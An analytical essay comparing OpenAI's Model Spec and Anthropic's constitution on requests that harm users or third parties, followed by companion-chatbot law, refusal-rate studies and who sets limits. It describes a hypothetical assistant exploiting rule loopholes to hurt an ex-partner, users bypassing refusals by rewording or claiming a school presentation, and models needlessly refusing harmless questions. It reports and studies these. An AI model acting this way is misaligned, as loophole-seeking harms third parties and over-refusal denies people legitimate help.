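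The 2026 edition adds guidance on following social norms and caring about people affected by the model's work. It also requires explicit and specific permission for side effects that harm others beyond what those norms allow. But this too is now a user-level rule, moved down from the root level, and the man would happily give his permission. Her humiliation is also what he wants, not a side effect. Her protection therefore depends on how broadly the model applies the instruction to minimise harm.

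Private information has stronger protection. The 2025 rule, again at the root level, forbade answering requests for private or sensitive facts about people, even when the facts are available online. The model could give a user a mayor's office phone number but not her personal one. An exception complicates the parent's case. The model may summarise or classify text that users supply themselves, but it may not add sensitive information that the text doesn't contain. A summary of the son's posts would probably be acceptable, while a verdict on his sexuality would be new sensitive information. If the parent asked the model to "classify" the posts, it would be less clear whether the rule allowed it.

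On dependence, the 2026 edition says the model should encourage contact with other people where this fits the user's goals, and should not become a substitute for relationships. The model should also avoid turning a request for help into an unwanted lecture. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe an August update that clarified how the model should relate to teenagers. Adults have more say than teenagers over how they use the model.

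Mowshowitz compared the 2026 text with its predecessor and found that the red lines were unchanged and the general approach was much the same. He complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't show the model what to do in difficult cases. The lava cake example seems to be an exception, because both simple answers are wrong.

### Anthropic's constitution

Mowshowitz contrasts the Spec's rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. The constitution, published in January 2026, generally relies on good judgement rather than strict rules, and it explains the reasons for the rules it does impose. It absolutely prohibits a short list of actions, such as helping to build biological weapons or producing sexual material involving children. The list does not cover the gambler, the ex-partner or the parent, so Claude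 has to weigh the considerations in each case.

For legal activities that endanger only the user, the constitution tells Claude to weigh the person's welfare against their autonomy and generally to "err on the side of their autonomy". It also warns against serving short-term impulses when doing so harms long-term interests. Claude can therefore tell the gambler it is worried about his rent, but should generally leave the decision to him.

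When a request could harm others, Claude considers how likely and severe the harm is, whether it can be reversed, and whether the people at risk have agreed to it. The constitution suggests imagining everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choosing the best response for all of them, much like the comparison between worried relatives and stalkers. In many cases, an openly stated bad purpose is enough reason to refuse. Claude should explain how to reset a bank password, but not to someone who says he wants to reset his grandmother's and steal her money.

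The constitution is more detailed about dependence. It accepts reliance that the person would endorse on reflection. For example, somebody who asks for code may not want to learn to write it. Somebody can also rely on Claude for emotional support, but Claude should show that it cares about the person having other support as well. This test has the same problem as informed preferences, since a lonely user may endorse the reliance because it has replaced everyone who might have objected.

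The constitution lists privacy among many values to weigh, including access to information and the safety of vulnerable groups. This gives Claude more discretion than a root rule would. Claude could help a tenant investigate a landlord, for instance, without needing an exception. But the son can also be less certain that every parent will get the same answer.

The table applies both sets of rules to the three requests. Its entries are inferences from the general rules, since a model's actual answer would depend on the details.

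| Request | Under OpenAI's Spec | Under Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| A gambler who earlier asked for help to stop wants a betting site | Ask if this is a deliberate exception, then accept his answer | Express concern about his longer-term interests, then usually leave the choice to him |
| A man wants a plan to humiliate his ex-partner | Refuse anything illicit, private or hateful; lawful cruelty is less clear | Refuse, because he has said that he wants to hurt her |
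| A parent wants to know from a son's posts whether he is gay | Summarise the posts if asked, but probably don't infer his sexuality | Weigh the son's privacy and safety against the parent's reasons, and probably decline |

The two texts are closest on the gambler, since under both the assistant would mostly let the gambler decide. They differ most on the ex-partner, where Anthropic asks for a judgement about cruelty and OpenAI relies more on whether the request falls into a listed category.

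### What the law requires for dependent users

Developers can change these documents at any time, so some legislatures have written a few of the protections into law, starting with chatbots that people treat as friends or partners.

California's SB 243, which the governor signed in October 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over many conversations. Bots used only for customer service are exempt. The law may well cover general assistants, because the definition depends on what a system can do rather than how the company advertises it.

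The act's requirements depend partly on the user's age:

- If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must make clear that it is an AI.
- The operator must maintain and publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, including referrals to crisis services.
- When the operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must by default give a reminder at least every three hours to take a break and that it isn't human.
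- The operator must take reasonable steps to stop the chatbot from showing minors sexually explicit images or telling them to engage in sexual conduct.
- From July 2027, operators must report each year on their crisis referrals to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention.

Someone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, also requires a protocol for suicidal users. It requires a reminder every three hours that the chatbot isn't human, for adults as well as minors.

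These laws deal with crises better than with habitual use. An early draft of the California bill would have made operators take steps against unpredictable rewards, which work much like a slot machine, and other ways of encouraging people to use a chatbot more, but legislators removed that requirement. The remaining rules would do little for most dependent users. In the four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, the heaviest user averaged 28 minutes a day with the chatbot, so a reminder after three hours might never have appeared.

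The EU's AI Act has a broader rule, in force since February 2025. It bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, if they materially distort someone's behaviour in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. A betting chatbot that singled out people in severe debt could fall under this ban. The Act doesn't list addiction as a separate vulnerability, so the ban would be harder to apply if the chatbot targeted addicted gamblers who were solvent.

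### Whether a loyal machine will find the gaps

Russell raises a more basic objection to limits in *Human Compatible*, arguing that people generally can't write prohibitions that stop a sufficiently intelligent machine from doing something it has an incentive to do. Governments have tried for thousands of years to write tax laws without loopholes and have failed, even though the people avoiding tax are no cleverer than the people writing the laws. A machine loyal to an unscrupulous owner would look for loopholes in each rule.

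If a developer forbids the man's assistant to write abusive messages to his ex-partner, but its objective is still to satisfy him, it could write a polite email telling her manager about an old mistake. If the developer then bans contact with her workplace, the assistant could still write to her landlord or her sister. The developer can add a rule for each gap, but learns of the gap because she has been harmed in a new way.

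Users can expose the same weakness by rewording a request, which takes much less intelligence. A parent who can't ask whether a son is gay can ask which dating app he would enjoy most. A rule that covers only explicit mentions of sexual orientation would miss the second question, though anyone who understood the rule's purpose would see that it should apply.

The natural reply is to teach the assistant the reasons along with the limits. Russell himself thinks the best way to prevent tax evasion is for people to want to pay their taxes. An assistant that gives weight to the ex-partner's interests has no reason to exploit a gap in the rules, because it judges the email to her manager to be as bad as an insult. Anthropic also argues that a model can learn the wrong lesson from narrow rules. If it is trained always to recommend professional help, even when that is useless to the person, it may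 learn that it should care more about protecting itself than about helping.

OpenAI has moved some way towards this view. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that OpenAI wants models to understand human values well enough to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. The 2026 Spec tells the model to follow both the letter and the spirit of its instructions, and Mowshowitz notes a new rule against getting round a prohibition by delegating the task or acting indirectly.

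Judgement also has drawbacks. A user can argue with a reason more easily than with a rule. The man might claim that his ex-partner is abusive and that exposing her will protect her next boyfriend, which could be true. Outsiders also find it harder to check whether a model has applied a reason correctly than whether it has disclosed a phone number. A developer can't simply inspect a model to confirm that it has learned the reason and not just a longer list of phrases to avoid.

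It therefore makes sense to combine fixed rules with reasons. A fixed rule suits cases where the harm is severe and exceptions are rare, such as making nude pictures of strangers. An assistant has to rely more on reasons where harmless and harmful requests look alike. Russell's objection still applies to a machine whose main objective is to satisfy its owner and whose limits are added afterwards, no matter how well those limits are explained.

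### How often assistants err in each direction

A limit can fail by letting a harmful request through or by blocking a harmless one. OR-Bench, a test that Justin Cui and colleagues presented in 2025, contains 80,000 harmless prompts that look like dangerous ones, and 600 toxic prompts for comparison. Across 32 models, those that rejected more of the toxic prompts also tended to reject more of the harmless ones, with a rank correlation of nearly 0.9.

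The correlation reflects how developers had trained those models, and it doesn't prove that reducing one error must always increase the other. In tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic reported that the model responded harmlessly to more than 99 per cent of requests that broke its rules and needlessly refused fewer than one in a thousand harmless requests. But most such tests use single messages whose purpose is fairly clear, so they provide little evidence of how a model would respond to the worried relative or the parent.

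Outside testers have found much higher rates of harmful compliance on subjects closer to the gambler's. In August 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate reported that it had repeatedly sent 60 prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs to the model behind ChatGPT and judged 53 per cent of the 1,200 answers harmful. When its researchers posed as 13-year-olds in ChatGPT itself, they could often get past a refusal by saying the information was for a presentation or a friend. The centre campaigns for stricter rules and chose prompts likely to draw harmful answers, so its figure isn't the failure rate in ordinary use.

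A study by Ryan McBain and colleagues at the research organisation RAND in the same month found both errors. Clinicians rated 30 questions about suicide by how risky a direct answer would be, and the researchers put each question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times. None of the three directly answered any question rated very high risk. ChatGPT and Claude always answered those rated very low risk, while Gemini often declined even to give basic statistics. Between these extremes, the chance of a direct answer didn't reliably fall as the risk rose.

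Models' responses to dependence may be easier to improve, at least on developers' own tests. In October 2025, OpenAI compared two versions of GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations with signs of emotional reliance. By its automated grading, the newer version behaved as intended in 97 per cent of them and the older one in 50 per cent. The developers have since replaced all these models, and OpenAI admits that its models still don't fully follow its 2026 Spec.

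Equal error rates can produce very unequal numbers of errors. Suppose an assistant gets a million requests about other people, of which 10,000 are harmful, and it gets 1 per cent of each kind wrong. It helps with 100 harmful requests and refuses 9,900 harmless ones. That would be a good record if the 100 requests were only for rude birthday poems, but a bad one if they came from people hunting for a partner in hiding. A developer can't tell from a single safety score which of these happened.

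### Who decides where the limits go

At present, AI companies mostly decide what users may ask of an assistant. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI writes its Model Spec and sets the boundaries, developers direct applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both.

In March 2026, OpenAI explained why it keeps its own role narrow. It said that if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society, it would be ruling on morality "at a very broad level". It has also said that under an earlier edition of its rules, no idea was off limits for discussion as long as the model wasn't causing significant harm. This does restrain the company, but deciding what counts as significant harm is itself a moral judgment. For example, a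 company that treats lawful cruelty more leniently than private phone numbers is taking a position on how much each matters.

Asking the public would give the limits more authority, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that OpenAI is inviting people to say where they disagree. People probably will disagree, judging by what 1,500 people in 75 countries wrote when asked how an AI model should always behave. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed the answers and found that only 49 per cent mentioned truthfulness, the most popular value, and fewer than a quarter mentioned any other single value. Some people requested safety limits, while others rejected them in terms such as "censorship".

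The answers came from English-speaking online workers and averaged 40 words, so they record first reactions rather than conclusions reached after discussing a case. Two people who coded a sample agreed only moderately on which values the answers expressed. Even so, the disagreement about limits is hard to attribute to careless wording.

Many respondents distinguished between what an AI should do by default and what it should do if asked. Ratings of paired answers can't record that distinction, but levels of authority accommodate it well. For example, users who dislike warnings about gambling can turn them off while others keep them. But settings can't resolve a dispute about the ex-partner, because the man and the woman would choose different settings for the same message.

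Public consultation doesn't automatically include everyone a model affects. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found only one attempt to let the public help write an AI constitution, and it was limited to Americans, although people everywhere use the models. Surveys of users also miss people who are affected by a model but don't use it. If agreement among everyone affected is to justify the limits, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose, some people who have been stalked, exposed to their families or humiliated at work should have a say before the developer decides which rules a user can switch off.
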